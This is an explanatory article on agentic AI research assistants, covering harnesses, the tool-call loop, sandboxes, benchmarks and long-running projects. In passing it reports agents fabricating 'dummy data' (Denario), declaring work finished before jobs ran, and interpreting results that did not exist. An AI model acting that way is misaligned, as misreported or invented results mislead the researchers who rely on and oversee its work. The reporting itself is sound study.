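# Agentic AI research assistants and how they change scientific workflows

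## What an agentic research assistant is

An agentic research assistant is software in which a language model carries out research and chooses each step itself. A researcher supplies a question and usually some data. The system opens the files, writes and runs analysis code, reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes continuing for hours until it has something to report. Researchers in fields from astrophysics to sociology use these systems for work done on a computer, such as searching the literature, cleaning and analysing data, running simulations and drafting papers.

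### Basic terms

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own it cannot open a file or run a calculation. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, including the request, any documents and everything that has happened so far in the session. The longest windows now hold millions of tokens, according to *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (Karjus, 2026), but they still fill up. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) notes that a long conversation leaves the window crowded or compressed, and the model then has trouble recovering early decisions and assumptions.

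A model acts by making a tool call, a short formatted request to, for instance, run a script. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the script and puts the output into the model's context window. That software is called the harness (or scaffold in some papers). It also assembles the model's instructions, keeps track of files and limits what the model may access. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions and uses the results to choose the next action. *The End of Code Review* (2026) specifies in its definition that the agent repeats this loop until it reaches its goal or meets a stopping condition, such as a limit on time or cost.

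Published comparisons of agents seldom separate the model from the harness. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI scientists built on models from seven providers, compares pairs of model and harness because the models don't all run through the same harness. The gaps between such pairs can be large. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were asked to reproduce published studies from their data and code. Claude Code fixed incompatible software without being told to, while Codex did so only some of the time. Given the same prompt as Claude Code, Codex averaged 47.2% accuracy on the tasks over three runs. The difference between the agents could come from the model, the harness, or a prompt that suited one agent better.

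A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to stop. The trace is the saved record of the run: actions, code, outputs and the model's written reasoning. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) says researchers should publish the full transcript along with the agent's instruction files and the name of the model behind each prompt. Barnes would also include a log of all file changes, because researchers also edit files by hand and the transcript doesn't record those edits.

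### One dataset, two ways of working

Suppose a researcher has a survey of 4,000 adults and wants to know whether people who sleep less have higher blood pressure. In single-turn use, the researcher describes the columns to a chat model and asks for a script, and the model writes one that relates blood pressure to hours of sleep. When the researcher runs it, it finishes without an error and prints a slope close to zero. But 400 people refused to answer the sleep question, and the survey firm entered 99 for each refusal, so the script treated those people as sleeping 99 hours a night. If everyone else averages 7 hours, the column's average is 16.2. That figure would have alerted anyone who saw it, but the script didn't print it because nobody had asked for it.

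An agent with the same job starts by opening the data file and printing a summary of each column. The sleep column shows a maximum of 99 and an average of 16.2. Those values are impossible, so the agent looks through the folder for the survey's codebook, finds that 99 means "refused", sets the 400 values to missing and reruns the analysis. The average drops to 7 hours and the slope changes. The agent checks the other columns for the same code, finds none, and reports the result, noting that it left out 400 answers and why.

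An agent won't always catch the problem. If it skips the summary, it makes the same mistake as the chat model and includes it in a finished report. The loop gives the agent a chance to notice the problem through four things that single-turn use lacks. The agent observes results, which is how it saw the 16.2. It keeps state, so the corrected data were still there when it reran the model. It chooses each step based on the last one, which led it to look for a codebook without being told to. It also decides when to stop, in this case after checking the remaining columns, though it could have stopped too early.

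A patient researcher could have reached the same answer by chat, completing the loop by hand by pasting each error message and summary table back into the conversation. Kim and colleagues similarly note that the chat model has no project folder of its own, does not run the tests that could prove its suggestions wrong, and leaves no reproducible trail of files. Many chat products can now run code, so a product's name does not reliably indicate whether it is agentic. Karjus considers a pipeline agentic when the model's output determines which action follows, which excludes a pipeline that calls a model many times in a fixed order.

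### Degrees of delegation

Researchers hand over very different amounts of work to AI models. In a chat, the researcher stays in charge of the project and the model provides an explanation, a criticism of a proof or a draft script.

A literature-search agent takes over one bounded job. In the system described in *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), the agent sends a query to a preprint server, reads the abstracts of the top 20 papers, fetches the full text of the promising ones and adds those it wants to a collection. It repeats this with new queries until the collection reaches a set size. OpenAI's deep research is a commercial search agent.

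A coding agent works inside the project's own folder, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and tries again after errors, while the researcher assigns tasks and redirects it. The agent can also be confined to that folder. In the social-science test above, each agent had the study's data and code, a list of scripts to run and results to look for, and no access to the web. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

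A persistent project assistant continues beyond a single session. Kim and colleagues cite Hermes Agent, which has a lasting memory and runs scheduled tasks, and OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own devices and replies through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. In research, useful persistence mostly means keeping project records in files. Kim and colleagues' own system, AutoOPT, stores every source, claim, experiment and postponed goal in a versioned folder, from which a later session reloads the project's state.

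The most autonomous assistants are pipelines that take a dataset or a topic and return a paper. The user may see nothing between the request and the manuscript.

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) grades scientific AI on four levels of autonomy. Level 1 is a specialised predictor with no agency. A level 2 system carries out stages of a study towards a goal set by a human. A level 3 system runs the whole cycle, from hypothesis through experiment to a revised hypothesis, with little intervention. A level 4 system, which the paper treats as a future prospect, invents new methods and instruments. The scale measures how much of the work people hand over, not the quality of the science, and the record of the early pipelines shows that the two can differ widely.

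### Earlier systems

Machines were doing research before language models existed. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about gene function, ran the physical experiments, interpreted the results and started again. The development of present-day agents began in 2022 with ReAct, short for "reason and act", which prompts a language model to alternate written reasoning with actions and to read the result of each action before continuing.

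Two systems in 2024 aimed to produce whole papers. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, generated ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments, wrote them up and passed the papers to an automated reviewer. The other, data-to-paper, was described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024). It led a model through 17 fixed steps from a dataset to a manuscript, and linked the numbers in the text to the code behind them. Ifargan and colleagues ran it five times on each of two public datasets and checked the ten papers by hand. Each run took about an hour. Eight papers were correct apart from minor wording errors, and two contained fundamental mistakes. Errors were much more common on larger tasks. Nine runs in ten went wrong when the goal was to repeat a published study that compared several machine-learning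 models, but one or two in ten did when the goal asked for fewer models. With two or three one-sentence comments from a person, even the harder papers were consistently accurate.

Agent Laboratory (2025) took a person's research idea through literature review, experiments and report writing. It could run through every stage autonomously, or in a co-pilot mode where a person approved each stage or sent it back with notes. Schmidgall and colleagues had it write 15 papers unaided, on five questions with three models, and asked ten doctoral students to review them. The students' average overall score was 3.8 out of 10, against about 5.9 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An automated reviewer gave the same papers 6.1, so a developer relying on it would have judged them publishable.

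The effect of human steering was less clear. Schmidgall and colleagues report that it raised overall quality, but the people who steered rated their experiments 2.38 out of 5, while the outside reviewers had given 3.2 to unsteered runs with the same model. The people steering had trouble getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind, and they may also have rated more strictly because they knew what they had wanted.

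Denario (2025) is a set of modules for ideas, literature, methods, analysis, writing and review, which a researcher can use one at a time or in sequence. For the analysis, a planning stage splits the task into sub-tasks and assigns an agent to each. A control agent records how each sub-task ended and starts the next. Its developers ran Denario from end to end hundreds of times, on data from astrophysics to neuroscience. According to the University of Cambridge, experts found most of the output unsuitable and about one result in ten interesting. Denario also invented data in some runs, and the team had to add an instruction against "dummy data".

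All of these figures come from models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are not estimates of what a pipeline would achieve in late 2026.

### What researchers use in late 2026

The usual research agent today is a general coding agent applied to a scientific problem. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls Claude Code and Codex the two dominant commercial ones. Claude Code's harness leads the work through set phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, while Codex's originally confined the agent at the operating-system level and let the model organise the rest. Codex has since added a planning mode and defined roles for sub-agents. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as the product for questioning ideas and acquiring knowledge, and Codex as the one for writing code and analysing results. Chat is still more widely used than coding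 agents. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey from February and March, 81% of respondents had tried AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent every week.

Specialists adapt these general agents with skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. OpenAI offers a package of skills for biology, covering genetics, protein structure and clinical evidence. AutoOPT is a set of skills for designing optimization algorithms, which computers use to minimise a function. Kim and colleagues used it, with a laptop and a $200-a-month subscription, to find a new method whose guarantee improves on the previous best by a factor of about 1.35. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof. Humans approve or revise every stage, interpret the results and write them up.

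Claude Science, which Anthropic released in beta on June 30, 2026, applies the same approach in an application for scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 skills and database connections, mainly for biology and chemistry, that can start other agents to handle parts of a job. The application runs on a laptop or a laboratory's own cluster, submits large computing jobs and asks before using new resources. Each figure comes with the code and software environment that produced it, a plain description and the full message history. A reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers it cannot trace and figures that do not match their code. The announcement gives no error rate for this reviewer, which would be useful given how automated review performed in Agent Laboratory.

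### Faster tasks and changed workflows

An agent may speed up one step of a project without changing the project's overall structure. For example, Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, studies how inherited gene variants affect the risk of a type of brain tumour. He told Anthropic that Claude Science had cut the time for a full analysis to roughly a tenth of what it had been. The research programme predates the software, and his group validated the results independently.

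A workflow changes when the steps come in a different order, when someone or something else does them, or when researchers can make many more attempts. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, built a system in Claude Science for writing long review articles. Sub-agents read thousands of papers and store each one's central claim and main quantitative finding in a database. The system then constructs a storyline and writes the sections, with a critic agent checking each writer. A review once took the team up to two years, and Lecoq now has about ten reviews. Software does the reading, and the team works with domain experts to improve the critics. This account comes from a vendor's launch announcement with no comparison group, and the number of reviews doesn't measure their quality.

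The number of attempts these systems allow may matter most. Data-to-paper wrote five papers from each dataset, testing different hypotheses. Each paper took about an hour, so a researcher could generate all five and pursue one. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues think Denario should be used this way, with the system covering many possibilities superficially and people exploring the promising ones more deeply. Ifargan and colleagues warned that the same speed could let a dishonest user repeat analyses until one produced a publishable result.

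Someone also has to check what the agents produce. Barnes observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but that a researcher may then need days or weeks to be convinced that it is correct.

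## How one cycle of the loop works

A run repeats the cycle of action and result many times, and the harness keeps a history of everything that has happened. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives this loop in about twenty lines of pseudocode, for a system that turns a raw dataset into a paper. The loop is simple, and agents differ mainly in what goes into the history, what the harness lets the code do, and what ends the run.

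### What the model receives and sends back

OmniScientist's history begins with a system prompt, which sets out the model's role and the rules of the study, and a task message, which contains a description of the data and the instruction to write a paper. The harness also supplies a list of tools and instructions for calling them. In the twentieth cycle, the model receives all of this plus the actions and results of the previous nineteen. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the history every time.

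Some harnesses send a shortened history to save space. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from the code of four published machine-learning papers. The researchers deleted functions from the code, and the agent had to rewrite them, run the experiments and report the results. An agent using GPT-4o solved 38.9% of the tasks with its full history and 32.4% with only the last five exchanges, a difference that could be due to chance. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did better with a summary of older exchanges than with the full history.

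The model's reply usually contains some reasoning followed by a tool call. AutoExperiment's agents could choose among ten tools, including ones for listing files, editing a file, running a script and submitting a final answer. The best-performing prompt simply told the model to think about which action to perform next. The choice depends on what the model writes, since the loop has no separate step that lists and scores possible actions. Because models usually pick tokens with some randomness, two runs with the same history can take different actions.

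### Running the code

The harness runs the code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. This protects the user's other files from a bad command. *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents for personal devices, gives each task its own container, which holds the files, data and programs the task needs. The harness resets the container before each execution so that leftovers from one run don't affect the next.

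The sandbox usually has limits. OmniScientist stops any script after 150 seconds and allows an experiment at most 50 steps. AutoExperiment allowed 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 of model use. Such limits affect the research as well as its cost, since an agent that has 150 seconds per script must choose lighter methods or divide a long computation into parts.

When the script ends, the harness returns the script's printed output and any error message. Some also return figures. The model sees only this output and any saved files it later opens. If a script calculates an average without printing it, the agent is as unlikely to notice an impossible value as the researcher in the blood-pressure example was.

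### Revising after an error

Kim, Wilf and colleagues show one complete AutoExperiment run, which took eight cycles. The agent had to write a missing loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training. It listed the files, read the paper and opened the incomplete file. It wrote the function in the fourth cycle and ran the experiments in the fifth. The script crashed because some of the numbers were on the graphics processor and others were on the main processor. The agent added a line that moved them to the same processor, ran the script again and submitted the results.

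The error was easy to fix because the message identified the problem. But no error message could have shown whether the agent's formula matched the paper's. The agent had chosen to divide a set of scores by their maximum, and the script would have run without an error even if the original code had scaled them differently.

Some systems build this kind of repair into a fixed routine. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) describes SPARK, a pathology system developed in Cologne. A language model proposes features of tumour tissue that might be informative and writes code to measure them. The system first tries each piece of code on ten test tiles, small sections of a scanned tissue slide, to see whether it runs and how long it takes. If the code fails, a code-review agent receives the error message and can revise the code up to three times.

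Testing the code on ten tiles is enough to reveal a missing library or a very slow calculation before the system processes a whole collection of slides, but not to check whether the code measures the intended feature. For example, code that mistakes pixels for micrometres would pass because it runs without an error and finishes on time. SPARK does limit what the model can propose, since every feature must be built from a few cell types and tissue regions supplied by an earlier processing step based on pathologists' annotations.

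Rewriting the code is only one possible response to a failure. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) also lists revising the plan, switching to another tool, restoring an earlier state, escalating the task and ending the run. If the plan is at fault, retrying the same code is often the wrong choice.

### Ending the run

In AutoExperiment, a run ends when the agent submits its answer, so the agent may stop too soon. According to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the most common stall is an agent that goes idle as if it had finished. The system described there has a separate monitor that waits for complete result files and sends the agent back to work if they do not meet the requirements, so the agent's final report does not end the run.

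OmniScientist uses an exit check written in ordinary code. When the agent tries to finish an experiment, the check tests whether a script ran successfully, whether it loaded the real data, and whether every reported number appears in the output of a script. It also requires at least four analyses. If a condition fails, the harness adds the reason to the history and the loop continues. Across 36 runs, this check and a similar one on the research idea rejected 115 attempts to finish. Only four runs passed both checks on the first attempt.

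Only one of the reasons for rejection concerned a number that did not appear in any output. The most common reason, with 51 rejections in 26 runs, was that the agent had left a statistically non-significant analysis among its findings. The check makes the agent move such an analysis out of the paper. The analysis stays in the trace and still counts in the correction for multiple tests, but someone who reads only the paper won't know about it.

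An agent can also fail to stop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a spending limit, a detector for lack of progress and a list of named end states in which an error never counts as success. No experiment supports this engineering advice. In *SciFi*, Liu and Gonski (2026) confine their system to well-defined tasks and have the agent repeat its work until it assesses the task as complete. Self-assessment can cover things that nobody thought to specify, but it depends on the judgement of the model that did the work. A coded check is stricter but covers less. OmniScientist's check can confirm that a program printed a number, but not that the program calculated the right quantity.

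### A complete run on quantum data

*Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues, 2026) describes a full analysis by an agent built on Claude Code. The agent studied colour centres, which are defects in a crystal that emit light and can store quantum information. The first dataset came from defects in diamond inside a cavity, a tiny structure that traps light. It contained 110 measurements, taken at different cavity tunings, of how quickly the light faded after a pulse. An emitter gives off light faster when the cavity is tuned to its frequency. The agent had to work out how many emitters were present and how strongly each was coupled to the cavity. It did not know that the team's earlier analysis had found one strong emitter and suspected a weaker second one.

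The researchers supplied one document describing the experiment, the data and the goals. It also contained a lot of expert knowledge, including physical constraints, advice on fitting and the instrument's response time (about 370 trillionths of a second).

**Survey and plan.** The agent first searched the literature and surveyed the data files with a skill that reports their format, dimensions and value ranges. The survey showed four possible peaks in the emission spectrum, so the agent considered at most four emitters, although the researchers' document had already suggested about four. The agent then chose five candidate models: four with one to four independent emitters, and one with two emitters that affect each other through the cavity. It checked the plan's sources and physics, corrected errors and saved the plan as a file.

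**Tools.** Next, the agent wrote a library of Python functions to simulate the models, fit them to data and plot the results. Because the functions are written before the analysis, a scientist can inspect or replace them, and the agent has fewer choices to make while results are coming in.

**Analysis.** The agent divided the plan into five phases and listed the outputs each had to produce. In each phase, it reviewed the earlier results, wrote a script, checked it for errors, and ran a short timing test before the full computation. It monitored the running script and could interrupt it, edit the code and restart it. Before moving to the next phase, the agent used another skill to check that the outputs existed, the calculations had converged and the log contained no errors.

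The independent-emitter models treat the fading light as a sum of decays, one for each emitter:

I(t) = r₁e^(−γ₁t) + r₂e^(−γ₂t) + …

Here r is an emitter's share of the light and γ is its decay rate, which depends on the cavity's tuning. Each additional emitter adds a term that lets the model fit the data more closely, so the agent ranked the models by Bayesian evidence, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises unnecessary flexibility. The models with three and four emitters still scored higher than the one with two. But their fitted lifetimes were shorter than the instrument's response time, so the agent rejected them as unphysical and chose two emitters.

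A program that only picked the highest score would have given the wrong answer here. The agent avoided this error by comparing an intermediate output with a fact about the instrument that the researchers had put in their document. Its result agreed with the earlier human analysis and described the weaker emitter more fully, largely because the agent fitted all 110 measurements together. The run took just over five hours.

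The second dataset was a single decay curve from a defect in silicon carbide, and nearly all of the agent's 32 candidate models fitted it. The researchers had asked for a way to compare the physical effects, so the agent took pairs of models that differed in only one effect and averaged the change in score across the pairs. By this measure, two effects were essential and the others had little support in the data.

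The agent made a mistake on the third dataset, which came from about ten emitters and took nearly 60 hours and $225 to analyse. One question was whether the emitters' frequencies drifted over time, which the researchers thought likely. The agent tried one simple form of drift, found that it worsened every fit and concluded that the data did not require drift. Kleidermacher and colleagues say the test was too narrow to support such a firm conclusion and the agent should have designed a better test. Nothing had crashed, and the conclusion followed from the numbers the agent had.

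The team also repeated the work to see how much it varied. They generated 30 plans from the same document and measured the overlap between each pair as twice the number of shared items divided by the total items in both. Two plans that each list five candidate models and have three in common would score 0.6. The average overlap was 0.64 for the diamond experiment and 0.84 for the single silicon-carbide defect. The analysis varied much less. In 35 analyses that started from the same plan, the middle half of the values for each diamond parameter spanned less than 1.8% of the median. All 35 also used the same function library, so an error in the plan or the library could have produced the same wrong answer every time.

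### What runs contain

The experiment stage in OmniScientist averages 36 steps and 31.8 code executions, so the agent runs code in almost every cycle. It makes no literature searches at this stage because it finished them while choosing its question. An average run produces about nine analyses, including those left out of the paper, so each analysis takes between three and four executions on average. With Claude Sonnet 5, a complete paper took 29 minutes and cost $2.63.

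OmniScientist's developers chose their own tasks, whereas *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used requests that people had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent. In August 2026, the team gave nine models the first message from each of 178 sessions, along with any attached files. All nine ran in the same harness, because changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Three language models then judged each of the 1,602 runs after opening the files that run had produced.

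Claude Opus 5 did best on this measure. In 75% of its runs, a majority of the judges rated the request fully satisfied, with no follow-up needed, compared with 40.1% across all nine models. These rates depend heavily on the judge. The strictest judge accepted 22.2% of all runs and the most lenient accepted 48.9%. No human expert scored the runs, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages.

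In 47.9% of runs, the model left no output file. Some of these runs were not failures, because the user needed only a written answer. The judges considered a file unnecessary in about a third of their assessments. But on the same requests, the share of runs without a file ranged from 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 74.7% for the worst model, so many runs must have left out something the user wanted.

The models also differed in how often they checked their own work. Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.9 verification actions per run, and Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.58. Models that checked more tended to score higher, although stronger models may simply do both. Runs in which a few tool calls failed, up to 5%, averaged 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.95 for runs with no errors and 4.36 for runs in which more than 15% failed. Brueckner and colleagues' explanation is that in an error-free run the model has usually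 attempted nothing difficult, while in the best runs it fails occasionally and recovers.

How a run ended mattered even more. Of the 1,602 runs, 1,354 stopped normally, and a majority of judges accepted 47.4% of those as fully satisfying the request. Of the other 248, 224 filled the context window, 14 ended in an error and 10 broke off during a tool call, and none won majority acceptance. An agent that saved results as it worked would at least leave the user something when the context window filled.

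### Interactive agents and fixed pipelines

AutoExperiment is an early test of whether letting the model choose its own steps helps. In a fixed pipeline, software retrieved relevant passages from the paper and the code, the model wrote the missing function, and the software ran the experiment once. In the alternative setup, an interactive agent could take any of ten actions in any order. GPT-4o solved 8.3% of the tasks in the pipeline and 35.3% as an interactive agent. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the rate rose from 27.8% to 33.3%. The benchmark had 85 tasks with one missing function, so o3-mini's gain was fewer than five tasks.

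Debugging probably accounts for much of the difference. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time, and the pipeline offered no second attempt. Extra reasoning was only a partial substitute for debugging, because it can't give a model the error messages that come from running the code. In the pipeline, o3-mini improved from 8.3% with no reasoning to 27.8% with about 8,000 reasoning tokens, then did slightly worse with more.

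Even with interaction, the agents were still unreliable. The success rate of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 36.5% with one function missing to 9.6% with two. These models are all old now, so the comparison between the two designs is more useful than the scores. In a newer test on only one dataset, Li and colleagues found that reducing OmniScientist's loop to a single pass lowered the quality of the paper.

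### How errors add up over many steps

Even a small error rate matters when a run has dozens of steps. Suppose each step is right with probability p, and the agent catches and repairs an error with probability d. A step then leaves a lasting error only if it goes wrong and the agent misses it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability that all n steps end up right is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

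The table shows the result when each step is right 98% of the time.

| Number of steps | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | 45% | 67% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 61% |

An OmniScientist experiment takes about 40 steps. An agent that never catches its errors would complete a 40-step run correctly 45% of the time. If it repaired three out of four errors, it would do so 82% of the time.

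The formula assumes that p and d are the same at every step and that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a column early on may get every later step wrong, while a run on an easy dataset may have no errors at all. So for the same average error rate, more runs are entirely correct than the formula predicts, and the rest contain more errors. The formula also treats every step as essential, although a mistake in a discarded plot does no harm. It shows how strongly the result depends on d, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

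The value of d differs greatly between kinds of error. A crash stops the program and produces a message, which the harness passes to the model, so the agent learns of the error without having to look for it. A wrong calculation produces a number that looks like any other, and the agent will notice the error only if it can compare the number with something else, such as the result of a second method or a known physical limit. The quantum agent could compare its lifetimes with the instrument's response time, but it had nothing similar against which to check its conclusion about drift.

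In AutoExperiment, 29.1% of runs recovered after a crash to code that ran, but only 18.6% ended with code that was also correct. More than a third of the repaired programs therefore gave wrong results.

In the 40-step example, suppose that three quarters of errors cause crashes, and that the agent repairs all of these but misses the rest. Then d = 0.75, and 18% of runs still end with an error. None of those runs has an unresolved crash in its log, so better debugging would not help. If the agent also caught half of the wrong calculations, d would rise to 0.875, and the share of fully correct runs would rise from 82% to 90%.

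## How a project is kept together over long runs

A research project is usually too big for one run. *Research-Native by Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the research platform AFS (Agent for Science) and reports usage figures for one 50-hour project. The project took 67 runs and 2,021 model calls that processed about 201 million tokens. About 161 million of these came from the provider's cache, mostly because the harness resends the history with every call. The other 40 million would still not fit in one context window.

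Sessions end when a computer restarts or the user reaches a usage limit. Some computing jobs take hours or days, and several agents may work on the same project. Anything the project will need later therefore has to be saved in a file.

Three files can be enough to keep a small project together. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) use an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every session, a report where the agent adds each experiment and derivation, and a to-do list. Their longest session without human intervention ran for over 20 hours.

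### The research log

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image classifier over about ten weeks. The network was a vision transformer, which normally uses attention (a way of weighing parts of the input against each other) to compare different places in an image. The agent could use attention only to compare channels, which are features the network computes, such as edges and textures. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this unusual restriction partly because it kept the agent from relying on well-known designs.

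The agent tested about 100 changes, one at a time. For each change, it went through the same steps:

1. Read the log of earlier experiments.
2. Choose one change and edit the code.
3. Write a log entry giving the reason for the change, any published work behind it, the exact edit and the expected cost.
4. Submit the training job and end the turn.
5. When the job finishes, read the results and add them to the entry.
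6. Keep the change if accuracy improved, and otherwise undo it.

Each entry has seven fields: title, motivation, literature, change, budget, result and status. Because the agent writes its reasons before the job runs, it can't adjust them to fit the result. If the session breaks off, the agent in the next session can also see what the job was meant to test. The researchers briefly dropped this template to save tokens, and the agent's decisions got worse.

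The log eventually grew too long for the agent to use well, so Safdar and Saadeldin had the agent write a short synthesis of what it had learned. The agent rewrote this synthesis from time to time and read it along with the log. They report that the agent's later proposals were more coherent.

Some entries were accurate when written but later misled the agent. One concerned Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points when the agent turned off Mixup and a related technique. The agent kept that setting when it moved to a larger network and to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. There, turning Mixup on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent retuned its settings only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each finding held and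 retesting the main findings when those conditions change.

The agent also failed to act on its own notes. Late in the project, it found a small improvement and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. During this period it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but its next proposal was usually another variation.

### Saving and undoing changes

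Version control software such as Git stores snapshots of a project's files, called commits, and can restore any of them. In the architecture study, each accepted change became a commit and the agent reverted the rest. Failed experiments therefore left no changes in the code, but their log entries still described what the agent had tried.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, and the first change accounted for about four fifths of the gain. Progress then slowed, and in one stretch of 29 experiments, the agent kept six changes, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

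The rule for keeping changes probably contributed to this slowdown. An agent that keeps a change only if it immediately improves the result can't find two changes that fail separately but work together. It also has no reason to return to an earlier version and develop it differently, and this agent never did. Git can store many parallel versions, so the restriction came from the researchers' rule. Safdar and Saadeldin think this rule explains most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes. That is plausible, but they made only one long run and did not test a different rule.

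### Jobs that take hours

Training and waiting in the cluster's queue took up about 90% of the ten weeks. An agent that keeps checking on a job uses tokens and may misread what it sees. Early in the study, the agent sometimes mistook a queued job for a running one and interpreted results that didn't exist. It also sometimes declared its work finished as soon as it submitted a job. The researchers gave it a small program that reported only "queued", "running" or "finished", and another that woke the agent when the job ended.

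A crash during submission can leave the agent with no record of whether the job started. AFS therefore logs each planned submission before contacting the cluster and records a receipt afterwards. If the receipt is missing, AFS searches the cluster for the job using an identifier it created, so it doesn't run the same experiment twice.

AFS also saves the conversation after every turn. When it resumes an interrupted run, it restores the conversation but rebuilds the instructions and the list of tools from the current files. Otherwise, if the researchers changed the rules on Tuesday, a run interrupted on Monday could continue on Wednesday under the old ones.

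### One history for a team of agents

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the research task of training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. All four agents used Claude Opus 5.5, and each had a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the training. Humans gave no research advice.

In 104 hours, the team raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The original developer's own instruction-following version scored 66.5. On a second set of tasks that the agents didn't know about, the team's model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9, so the two models were about equally good. The project cost about $12,000, mostly for GPU time.

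Athanor runs two loops at the same time, and both use one shared history. In simplified form:

```
# Each agent
while research is open:
    evidence = read(history)        # own and teammates' results
    request = choose_next_step(evidence)
    submit(request)                 # returns at once

# The environment
while jobs can run:
    add new results to history
    for each job that is ready:
        start it in the background
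```

The agents decide what to try, and the environment runs the jobs, scores the models and records the results. An agent can have several experiments running at once, and the environment notifies it when one finishes. This matters because a typical turn of an agent's work lasted 4 seconds, while a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours. Agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs and used no tokens while they waited.

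The project's history has four parts: a journal of every request and change of status, a lineage showing which earlier models went into each new one, the full transcripts of the agents' sessions, and the version history of their files and notes. It is stored separately from the agents' servers. The cloud platform took back three of the four servers during the project, and each time the agent resumed on a new server after 11 to 69 minutes. The team lost 23 GPU-hours of unfinished work, out of more than 3,000, and any files stored only on the old servers' disks.

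Detailed records also helped the agents find the causes of problems. One agent read its model's unfinished answers and discovered that many were stuck repeating the same text, which scores alone would not have shown. It changed the training so that the model lost points for such loops, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents adopted the change within six hours of its first use.

The agents had access to a shared history but did not cooperate at first. For almost 16 hours, they read each other's files but left no notes for their teammates and copied none of their models. Then the operator told them that the final result would be the team's, a rule missing from their instructions. One agent copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and from hour 21 every new best model combined work by several agents.

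A shared history also doesn't ensure that a team tries different ideas. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public dataset as their main training data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. They had not yet exchanged notes, so they probably made the same choice because they were copies of one model with the same preferences. By the fourth day, they were all refining variants of a single model. The score had reached 60 on the first day and gained only about seven more points over the next three days. The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. One agent noted that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

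### Summaries and stores of findings

A long conversation fills up with error messages, abandoned attempts and discussions of what the user wants. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each project a main session that contains only the goal, the key decisions and approved summaries. Specialist agents read papers, develop ideas or run code in their own sessions and send back short reports.

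A coordinating agent that delegates work to specialist agents may know only what they report. Suppose a specialist drops a third of a dataset because of missing values and reports only the final estimate. The coordinator has no reason to question the estimate and may build the next experiment on it. Keeping the full record accessible reduces this risk. AFS, for example, replaces old tool results in the context window with short markers but saves the complete results in a log that the agent can reread.

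Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that organises summaries of its work in a structured store called a world model. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel, adds summaries of the results to the store, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. At the end it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

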